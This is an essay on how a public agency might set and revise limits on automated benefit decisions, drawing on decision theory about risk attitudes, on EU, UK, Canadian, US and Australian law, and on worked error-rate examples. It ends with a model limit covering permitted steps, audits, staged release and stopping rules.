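Suppose Asha and Ben both apply for a benefit. A caseworker would award either of them £500. An automated system has a 50% chance of working and awarding £1,200, and a 50% chance of being faulty and awarding nothing. The agency can send one of them to the caseworker and the other to the system. Asha is cautious and prefers the certain £500, while Ben prefers the gamble. A pound does both of them the same amount of good.

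| | System works | System is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: caseworker for Asha, system for Ben | Asha £500, Ben £1,200 | Asha £500, Ben £0 |
| Plan 2: system for Asha, caseworker for Ben, and £10 extra for each | Asha £1,210, Ben £510 | Asha £10, Ben £510 |

Both prefer Plan 1. But if the system works, Plan 2 pays them £1,210 and £510, while Plan 1 pays £1,200 and £500. If it is faulty, Plan 2 pays £510 and £10, while Plan 1 pays £500 and nothing. Plan 2 is therefore certain to turn out better, unless it matters which of them gets the larger sum.

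The conflict in this example depends on four conditions:

- Asha and Ben have different attitudes to risk, and both attitudes are reasonable.
- The agency never chooses an option when everyone prefers another (economists call this ex ante Pareto).
- The agency never chooses an option when another is sure to turn out better (statewise dominance).
- The agency judges a result by how well off people are, without regard to who they are.

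Blessenohl's proof concerns people who follow Buchak's theory but have different attitudes to risk. Nebel shows that a similar conflict can arise even if everyone has the same attitude, as long as it departs from expected utility theory.

Asha and Ben agree about the odds, so Mongin's point about people who agree for contradictory reasons doesn't remove the problem. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, argues that a unanimous preference is very hard to override when people share the same evidence and probabilities, know what is good for them and have reasonable attitudes to risk. Asha and Ben meet all these conditions.

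#### Blaming the attitudes

Defenders of expected utility theory can reply that the problem lies in the attitudes themselves. They can point to a puzzle about a lottery with 100 tickets, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
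| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, but C to D. Tickets 1–89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A matches C and B matches D. Expected utility theory therefore treats this pattern as inconsistent, while Buchak's theory permits it.

Following such attitudes also has a practical drawback. Nebel shows that one rule that respects them can lead a decision-maker to refuse free information. The same could happen with Asha and Ben. If the agency first tested whether the system worked, it would choose Plan 2 whatever the test showed, since Plan 2 gives the better result in both cases. An agency that wanted to keep to the plan both claimants prefer would therefore have a disturbing reason to avoid auditing the system.

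But Cibinel points out that returning to expected utility theory isn't enough to end the conflict. If we can measure wellbeing separately from people's choices between gambles, someone can obey the theory and still be cautious about risks to their own wellbeing. Asha might be such a person. To remove the conflict, defenders would also have to show that everyone should be neutral about risks to their wellbeing, which is a much stronger claim.

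#### Choosing between the people and the results

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would let the agency go against what Asha and Ben prefer. He thinks it should combine people's attitudes to risk into one, giving extra weight to the more cautious people, and use the combined attitude to judge the total result. Mogensen objects that it makes little sense to consult people's attitudes out of respect and then choose what all of them like less. Pettigrew replies that the agency has to justify its attitude to risk to the people affected, but not the choice that follows from it. Mogensen finds this unconvincing because an official who picked Plan 2 would have little to say to either claimant.

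The dispute matters for the improved system, which has a 4% error rate when it works. On average it gets 88,900 decisions right, 900 more than the caseworkers, but under the cautious attitude, *r*(*p*) = *p*², it scores about 5,400 lower than they do. If the agency takes a weighted average of these two attitudes, it will prefer the caseworkers once the cautious attitude has more than about 14% of the weight, even though every applicant has a better chance of a correct decision with the system.

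Other responses try to avoid the dilemma. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes judging options by the complaints people could make about them, taking account of those people's attitudes to risk. Cibinel's later paper explores the idea that wellbeing isn't all that matters when we judge a result. A result that gives one person 10 units and another nothing might be better than 5 units each if both wanted to gamble, and worse if both were cautious.

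The difficulty is that attitudes to risk would then affect decisions that involve no risk. An official dividing a fixed sum between two claimants might have to give one priority because of the claimants' attitudes to risk. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) presents the related result that no way of evaluating people's wellbeing can be rational, respect their preferences and also ignore their attitudes to risk when nothing is uncertain.

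For benefits, Plan 1 seems the better choice when the gain from Plan 2 is as small as £10. The claimants bear the risk, and neither of them would prefer Plan 2. The case for respecting individual attitudes to risk is weaker when a single fault would affect thousands of people, because each person's preferences about their own claim don't account for how the fault would affect everyone else.

### A cautious default

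An agency usually doesn't know each claimant's attitude to risk. Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone else, we should use their attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. As a rough limit, Buchak suggests that it's reasonable to give the worse half of the possible outcomes up to five times as much weight as the better half. The attitude *r*(*p*) = *p*² is within this limit, since it gives the worse half three times as much weight.

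The argument for this default is that a reasonable person could complain if we took too much risk on their behalf, but not if we took too little. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* objects that Buchak doesn't explain this asymmetry. Buchak later offered another justification, which treats a person's possible futures rather like different people and gives priority to the worst off among them. But that argument seems to apply even when we know that someone likes taking risks, and in that case Buchak thinks we should follow their attitude. Buchak (2026) has since developed a single framework that connects taking risks for one person with distributing benefits and burdens among many.

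People left waiting can complain about too much caution. In the earlier example, caseworkers took eight weeks and wrongly refused 5% of entitled applicants, while the system took two weeks and wrongly refused 12%. If prompt payment is worth 100 and refusal 0, payment in the eighth week might be worth 40 to a tenant who faces eviction in the fourth week, and 95 to someone with savings. With the same cautious attitude, *r*(*p*) = *p*², the tenant would prefer the system and the person with savings would prefer the caseworkers.

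| | Caseworkers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant facing eviction | 0.95² × 40 = 36 | 0.88² × 100 = 77 |
| Claimant with savings | 0.95² × 95 = 86 | 0.88² × 100 = 77 |

So a cautious default doesn't automatically favour the slower human process.

Philosophers also disagree about how a person's vulnerability should affect the risks we take for them. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Hecht argues that we may gamble for someone if it could lift them to a minimally decent life, while Jonker thinks vulnerability gives us especially strong reasons for caution when we don't know the person's attitude to risk. The tenant's case supports Hecht, at least when the cautious option is certain to leave someone below that minimum.

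Buchak's default also handles shared faults poorly. Buchak defends a general principle of fair distribution by asking what we would choose if we didn't know who we would turn out to be. Someone in that position has a 12% chance of being wrongly refused whether the caseworkers or the system decides, so they should be indifferent between the two, however cautious they are. Even if we are cautious on behalf of an unknown individual, we must still decide separately how much risk of a collective disaster to accept.

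### Whether officials must honour a claimant's caution

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* suggests that whether officials have a duty to follow claimants' attitudes to risk depends on what those attitudes are. Some people may value safety itself, so an official who gambles with their claim takes away something they care about even if the gamble succeeds. Others may be cautious only as a way of pursuing their goals. If an official takes a risk for them and they get the money, they have everything they wanted.

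An attitude of the second kind may deserve no more deference than a shopper's habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces. It might deserve more if it is part of someone's character, but even a cautious person may be happy for somebody else to make bolder decisions for them. By contrast, Jonker (2020) argues in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* that respect for people's autonomy requires decisions to respond to their attitudes to risk.

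*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a review of many experiments, which found that people's decisions for others had little to do with what they thought those others would choose. People were sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes less. This suggests that they don't feel strongly bound to follow other people's attitudes to risk, but it doesn't settle whether they should.

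The agency can ask claimants how cautious they want officials to be on their behalf, instead of inferring this from the gambles they would take themselves. It should ask separately about failures that affect many people at once. A survey could ask claimants to choose between a service that wrongly refuses about 12,000 people every year and one that wrongly refuses 5,000 in nine years out of ten but 75,000 in the tenth.

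People will give different answers, and no formula for collective caution combines them neatly. *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi, 2020) considers two natural requirements: society should become more cautious when its members do, and it should prefer whatever everyone prefers. To meet both, society must copy one individual's attitude to risk whenever people's rankings of risk-free outcomes stay the same. An agency that doesn't want to give one person that power can put the two services to a vote, so that people at least see the disaster they might be accepting.

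## Writing the limit, and changing it

The law already settles some questions about automation, so a body writing an autonomy limit has to start with the law. For example, claimants would still have a right to appeal even if nine in ten taxpayers would give up appeals to save money. Within the law, the body can often find an arrangement that claimants and taxpayers disagree about less.

### What the law requires

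#### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation can make them only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A benefits agency usually needs such a law because, under the GDPR's preamble, public authorities should not rely on consent when they have much more power than the person. In practice, national parliaments decide whether a system may refuse a benefit without human involvement.

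The EU's highest court interprets Article 22 broadly. In 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores (Court of Justice of the EU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*). It held that a score is itself an automated decision if it "plays a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit (Cloisters, *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). By the same reasoning, an agency may be breaking Article 22 if its caseworkers reject almost every claim that a system flags, even though a person signs each refusal. In a February 2025 case involving the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data.

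The European Commission wants to make it easier to automate decisions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes the proposal as a move away from Article 22's general ban. Member states seemed less keen, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text left out the Commission's changes to the article's structure. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks with the Parliament and the Commission come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

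The EU's AI Act will add further duties for AI that helps public authorities grant, refuse, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, because it classes such AI as high-risk. These systems will need risk management, good data, records and human oversight, and public bodies must assess their effects on fundamental rights before using them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the Act also requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). The Slovenian regulator AKOS says they will now apply from 2 December 2027. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's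 averaging.

#### The United Kingdom

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 in British law. It allows most fully automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, reach a human and contest the result. These safeguards cover approvals as well as refusals. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, so an agency could automate housing benefit more easily than disability benefit. *Humans in the Lead*, from LOTI, a group that helps London councils use technology, calls the change a relaxation of earlier restrictions.

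A decision counts as fully automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can define what that means in particular cases, with Parliament's approval, so a future government could count a quick glance at a screen as meaningful. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

#### Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. In its 2023 version, systems at Levels I and II may decide alone, while a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and a committee of ministers must approve a Level IV system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive covers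 simple rule-based software as well as AI, and that it applies even when an officer makes the final decision. A June 2025 amendment strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Canadian federal departments score their own systems using the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A department that gets at least 80% of the points for precautions can deduct 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, is in Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 81, or 48%, which moves it to Level II, where it may make decisions without human involvement.

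Consultation questions carry only 10 of the 77 points for precautions, so a department with no points for consultation could still score 87% and get the deduction. Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest score when they don't know an answer, which rewards ignorance about risks. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can at least check them.

#### The United States and Australia

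In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before it ends their welfare payments. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to offer appeals when AI is a main basis for decisions about benefits, to test and monitor the AI, and to train the people who oversee it. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memo doesn't bind the states, which run much of American welfare.

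Australian social security law lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the country's privacy law must disclose the kinds of significant decisions that computers make, or help make, using people's personal information.

| Rules | May a system refuse a benefit alone? | Who mainly sets the level of risk? |
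|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually only if a law authorises it | National parliaments |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, if other law allows it and the system meets the Act's duties | EU legislators, who chose the high-risk uses |
| UK Act | Usually, with four safeguards | The agency, within definitions that ministers can change |
| Canada's Directive | Only at Levels I and II | The department, by scoring its own system |
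| US federal memo | Yes, with testing, oversight and appeals | The agency and its chief AI officer |
| Australian social security law | Yes | The head of the department |

These rules mostly regulate procedure, and none of them states how many wrongful refusals are too many. An agency that complies with them therefore still has to choose an error rate.

### Whether minimums should be fixed

A fixed minimum protects people from a bad survey or a hostile majority. Republicans in the access-fraud survey were much stricter about "welfare" than about unemployment insurance, and a person's right to a hearing should not depend on which word a researcher used. Minimums also restrain agencies under pressure to save money, and they protect claimants who expect so little that they might agree to give up safeguards they will later need.

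The main argument against fixed minimums is that they can outlast the reasons for them. Suppose the automated system improves until it wrongly refuses only 2% of entitled people, while caseworkers still refuse 5%. A ban on automated refusals would then cause 3,000 more wrongful refusals each year among the 100,000 entitled applicants. In an emergency like Togo's, such a ban could stop payments altogether. A minimum can also encourage agencies to comply in form only, for example by hiring someone just to click "confirm".

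These objections apply mainly to rules about who makes the decision. However accurate the system becomes, claimants still benefit from a right to reasons, a prompt appeal before a person and continued payment during the appeal. It makes sense to fix those rights in law but regularly review the list of automated steps. A maximum error rate should apply to caseworkers too, since a wrongful refusal by a person also harms the claimant.

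### Letting the system approve but not refuse

An agency can avoid much of the conflict by letting the system approve claims but not refuse them, and sending the rest to caseworkers. If the system approves 70% of the 100,000 entitled applicants in two weeks instead of eight, it saves 420,000 weeks of waiting, which is 70% of what full automation would save.

The remaining cost is wrongful payments. Suppose 20,000 people who aren't entitled also apply. Caseworkers wrongly pay 5% of those they see, while the system wrongly approves 10% and passes the rest to caseworkers.

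| | Caseworkers decide everything | System may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of waiting saved | 0 | 420,000 |
| Wrongful refusals by the system | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongful refusals by caseworkers | 5,000 | 1,500 to 5,000 |
| Wrongful payments | 1,000 | 2,900 |

The number of wrongful refusals depends on which claims the system approves. If it approves only easy claims that caseworkers would have approved anyway, the total stays at 5,000. If it is just as likely to approve claims they would have wrongly refused, the total falls to 1,500.

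Taxpayers would have to accept 1,900 more wrongful payments. If wrongful refusals don't fall at all, claimants would wait about 221 fewer weeks in total for each extra wrongful payment. The average answer in the access-fraud survey was 192 ineligible recipients per 1,000 eligible ones. At that rate, 3,500 fewer wrongful refusals would justify 672 of the extra payments, and the time saved would have to justify the other 1,228, at about 342 weeks each. Taxpayers may still say no, but the agency is now asking them to risk money rather than asking claimants to risk losing their rent.

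This design also reduces the role of *β*, the harm of a wrongful refusal compared with a wrongful payment. In the earlier example, sending a claim to a caseworker who always decides correctly counted as 0.2 of a wrongful payment. The system should therefore approve a claim if the chance that the applicant isn't entitled is 20% or less. *β* doesn't affect that threshold, because approving a claim can't cause a wrongful refusal. People can still disagree about the 0.2, which includes the harm of waiting.

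#### What can go wrong

The system should approve only full awards and leave partial ones to caseworkers, because approving a partial award means refusing the rest of the claim. Someone entitled to £500 a month who gets £300, for example, loses £200 a month.

A wrongful payment can also hurt the person who receives it, because the agency may demand the money back years later, as the Dutch tax authority did with parents in the childcare benefits affair. An agency that automates approvals to save time should bear the cost of its own mistakes and reclaim money only from people who misled it.

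Caseworkers may become suspicious of every claim they receive, because the system has declined to approve it. Here they would receive 30,000 valid claims and 18,000 invalid ones, so the invalid share would rise from about 17% to 37.5%. To stop the system from influencing refusals, the agency can hide the system's scores from caseworkers and mix in some claims that the system would have approved.

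Some applicants will learn what gets a quick approval and write their claims to match. Random checks on approved claims can detect this and let the agency estimate its wrongful payments.

### Letting applicants choose

An agency could let each applicant choose between an automated decision in two weeks and a caseworker's decision in eight, so it wouldn't need one limit for everyone.

Applicants who urgently need money may have to take the faster route, so an agency that treated such choices as evidence of risk tolerance would conclude that its poorest applicants tolerate the most risk. An emergency payment for everyone who waits would make applicants' choices a better indication of the risk they are willing to accept.

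Long queues can also distort people's choices. Suppose the agency expects 30,000 people a year to choose a caseworker and staffs for that number, but 50,000 do. After a year, 20,000 claims remain, about 35 weeks of work. New applicants would then wait about 43 weeks instead of eight, and many who still prefer the human route would give up on it. The agency should therefore promise a maximum wait for the human route and pay for enough staff to keep that promise.

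The Danish university admissions system ranks every applicant by school grades, but applicants can also ask for people to assess them (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024, *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*). Those who get in through human assessment, 19% of the students studied, have lower grades on average but are more likely to graduate. Earlier research suggests that the higher graduation rate is mainly due to who asks for an assessment, not how carefully the assessors choose. A benefits agency that compared error rates between its two routes could likewise mistake a difference between applicants for a difference between decision-makers.

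Danish applicants keep their grade ranking when they ask for a human assessment, so they don't have to give up one route to try the other. Letting the system approve applications but not refuse them has a similar advantage, because everyone has a chance of a quick approval and a person assesses anyone who doesn't get one. An agency could still let people opt out of automated assessment entirely.

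### Whether human review works

Many rules assume that a person will catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence that people can do what the policies require. People often defer to a computer when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Green argues that oversight can make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets agencies and suppliers blame the person overseeing it.

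The Danish study suggests that human intervention can also have a downside. Nielsen and colleagues used past admissions to test how well computer models predict which students will finish their degrees. Given one student who graduated and one who dropped out, a simple model scores the graduate higher 68.5% of the time, compared with up to 64.6% for grade averages combined with the study programme.

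The researchers then asked which students the universities should have turned away if they had to cut admissions by 10%. Among students admitted through human assessment, those the models ranked lowest graduated at a rate at least 6.5 percentage points lower than the students the assessors ranked lowest. The paper estimates that using even the weakest model for all admissions would raise government revenue by $86 million for each year's intake. Letting people override the model would cost an estimated $15.6 million a year, about 18% of that gain.

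Nobody had used the model to admit students, so the harm from overrides is an estimate. The study also measured success by graduation and tax revenue, which matter less in deciding whether someone is legally entitled to a benefit. A university place given to one applicant is lost to another, whereas correcting a wrongful refusal of benefits usually takes nothing from other claimants. So the study is good evidence that human judgment can be less accurate than a simple model, but weaker evidence that overrides would be harmful in a benefits office.

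Regulators have recently become more specific about what good review requires. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, discussed common misconceptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that oversight is no "silver bullet" and that a system needing frequent human correction isn't ready for use. It also recommends workload limits, practice without the system's help, and authority for reviewers to stop the whole system without fear of punishment. Dutch guidance from July 2025 requires reviewers to consider relevant factors that the algorithm didn't, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how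 many wrongful refusals reviewers would catch.

An agency can test how well reviewers catch the system's mistakes by planting files that contain known errors, as the EDPS suggests. Suppose reviewers check every refusal the system proposes, and those refusals include 12,000 of 100,000 entitled people. To match the caseworkers' error rate of 5%, reviewers must catch 7,000 of those mistakes, or 58%. If they spot 130 of 200 planted errors, their true success rate is probably between 58% and 72%, so even the low end is just enough. If they spot only 60, about 8.4% of entitled people would still lose their benefit. Real mistakes may be harder to notice than planted ones, so the test may overstate how many the reviewers catch.

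The time spent on each file matters too. If the system also proposes to refuse 18,000 people who aren't entitled, reviewers have 30,000 files to check. At two minutes each, one employee could check them all in less than a year. At half an hour each, the agency would need about ten employees to finish in a year. A limit that requires "human review" without specifying time or staff would allow either.

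Green would shift the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. It would then have to publish its case and get democratic approval before using the system. This would make the agency test its reviewers before relying on them, though it wouldn't guarantee good decisions, since elected bodies can also be careless.

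### A model limit

The limit below is for the invented benefit. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real agency would set its own based on its measurements and the views of the people it consulted.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted steps | The system may collect and check documents and approve full awards. It may not refuse, reduce, suspend or reclaim a benefit. Any step not listed needs a person's approval. |
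| Maximum error | The service as a whole may wrongly refuse at most 5% of entitled people, and at most 7% in any group. At most 4% of automated approvals may be wrongful payments. |
| Review | Caseworkers decide all other claims without seeing the system's score. They have a daily maximum number of cases and receive occasional test files. |
| Appeal | A different official decides within two weeks. Existing payments continue until then. |
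| Staged release | The system handles 1% of claims for three months, then 10% for three months, then all of them. An independent auditor must approve each increase. |
| Stopping | Automated approvals stop if a weekly check of 100 finds eight or more wrongful payments, if appeals take longer than four weeks, or if a caseworker reports a suspected shared fault. |
| Changes | The agency, the auditor or the claimants' council can tighten the limit at once. Only elected officials can loosen it, after a published audit and a vote of claimants. |
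| Next measurement | The auditor measures errors every three months. The agency measures risk tolerance every two years and before adding any permitted step. |

The list of permitted steps matters most for AI agents, which can take actions that nobody anticipated. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for its actions. They propose tying each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. A simpler option, which an agency can use now, is to name one official who answers for the system and can withdraw its permissions.

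#### Errors in each group

An average can hide a group that the service treats badly. If 90% of entitled applicants face a 4% risk of wrongful refusal and the other 10% face a 14% risk, the average is exactly 5%, which meets the overall maximum, but the smaller group's risk exceeds the group maximum of 7%. The auditor should also compare waiting times, because a system could refuse nobody and quickly approve people with one employer, yet leave most people with irregular work waiting.

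The rate of wrongful refusals is hard to measure in small groups. If the auditor checks 460 decisions about entitled people in a group and finds that 5% were wrongful refusals, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. If the auditor finds the same 5% in only 100 decisions, the true rate could easily be above 7%. The auditor may therefore need to check a larger share of the decisions about a small group, or all of them.

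#### Why appeals understate error

Successful appeals undercount an agency's mistakes, but agencies often use them as a measure because they already count them. Green notes that many people are unable to use a right to review. They may miss the deadline, fear an investigation, be too ill to argue or not understand the letter. Some apply again instead, so the agency records a new claim and never discovers its mistake.

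Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 5,000 of the 100,000 entitled applicants. If one in ten of them appeals and 60% of those appeals succeed, the agency reverses 300 decisions. Counting only these reversals, it could report an error rate of 0.3% when the true rate is 5%. If it moved appeals online and half as many people appealed, the reported rate would fall to 0.15% even though its decisions were no more accurate.

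The people who appeal also aren't typical. Someone with an adviser or a confident relative is more likely to challenge a refusal, so the groups that appeal least may have the most uncorrected mistakes. An appeal that repeats the same faulty check will confirm the original error. A rise in appeals may not mean that decisions have become worse, since AI makes it easier to file one.

A random audit avoids most of these problems. An independent auditor picks refusals at random, contacts the people concerned and checks the facts again. Suppose the agency refuses 22,000 claims and the auditor finds that 20% of the sampled refusals were wrongful. That implies about 4,400 wrongful refusals in total, including those nobody appealed. The audit still misses entitled people who never applied, so the agency needs a separate survey to find them.

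Appeals are still useful as a warning, especially if many concern the same document or database. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, then use these records to find and correct problems. It also proposed making appeals timely, effective and easy to use, which would make them a better guide to errors.

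#### Releasing and stopping the system

Staged release limits how many people a fault can affect before someone notices it. With 120,000 applications a year, the 1% stage covers about 300 claims in three months. A fault that affects one claim in ten will appear in about 30 of them. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000, perhaps a mix-up between people with the same name and birthday, has a 26% chance of appearing at all. The 10% stage covers about 3,000 claims, which raises the chance to 95%. Some faults appear only at certain times, such as the end of the tax year, so the weekly checks have to continue after full release.

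Stopping rules trade missed faults against false alarms. In the invented example, about 2.8% of automated approvals are wrongful payments, so a weekly check of 100 should find about three. If the trigger is eight or more, chance alone would set it off in roughly one week in 140, or about a 30% chance of a false alarm each year. If a fault raised the rate to 10%, the check would have a 79% chance of detecting it in the first week and a 96% chance within two. A lower trigger would find faults sooner but stop the system more often, making people wait each time.

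An agency can stop a system only if it has another way to decide claims. Caseworkers handle 48,000 of the 120,000 claims a year while the system approves the rest, but they would have to handle all of them if it stopped. If the agency has dismissed the extra staff this would require, managers will be tempted to ignore an alarm. The limit should specify who will do the work during a stop, or require temporary payments to people who are waiting. After finding a shared fault, the agency should reopen every affected decision itself instead of waiting for people to appeal.

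#### Loosening and tightening

Tightening the limit should usually be quicker than loosening it, because a fault can harm thousands of people before a committee can meet. But if anyone can tighten the limit and almost nobody can loosen it, each small scandal will lead to another restriction. The delays these restrictions cause rarely make the news, so few officials will argue for the people kept waiting. One remedy is to let emergency restrictions expire after three months unless elected officials confirm them. Every scheduled review should also include a check on whether the limit is too strict.

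The agency shouldn't loosen the limit just because a supplier has released a better model. A new version may make fewer mistakes overall but more for one group, so it should go through the staged release again. The EDPS advises agencies to review their oversight whenever they update a system, since staff may have learned to spot mistakes that the new version doesn't make.

People's tolerance for risk needs to be measured again, as well as the system's error rate. Suppose better software cuts the wait for a caseworker's decision from eight weeks to three. An AI system that decides in two weeks would then save one week instead of six, and survey answers based on an eight-week wait would be a poor guide to the risk people would accept. People may also have become more comfortable with automation, or have heard about a disaster in another country.

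If the system eventually wrongly refused fewer people than caseworkers do, it would pass the test of speed against error, and the agency would have a serious reason to consider automated refusals. The agency should ask claimants first, because some may still want a person who can make an exception, and a single fault in the system could affect thousands of them at once. In a trial, the system and caseworkers could decide the same claims separately, while an auditor checked every disagreement and a sample of the cases where they agreed. Until the results were in, only a caseworker's refusal would count.
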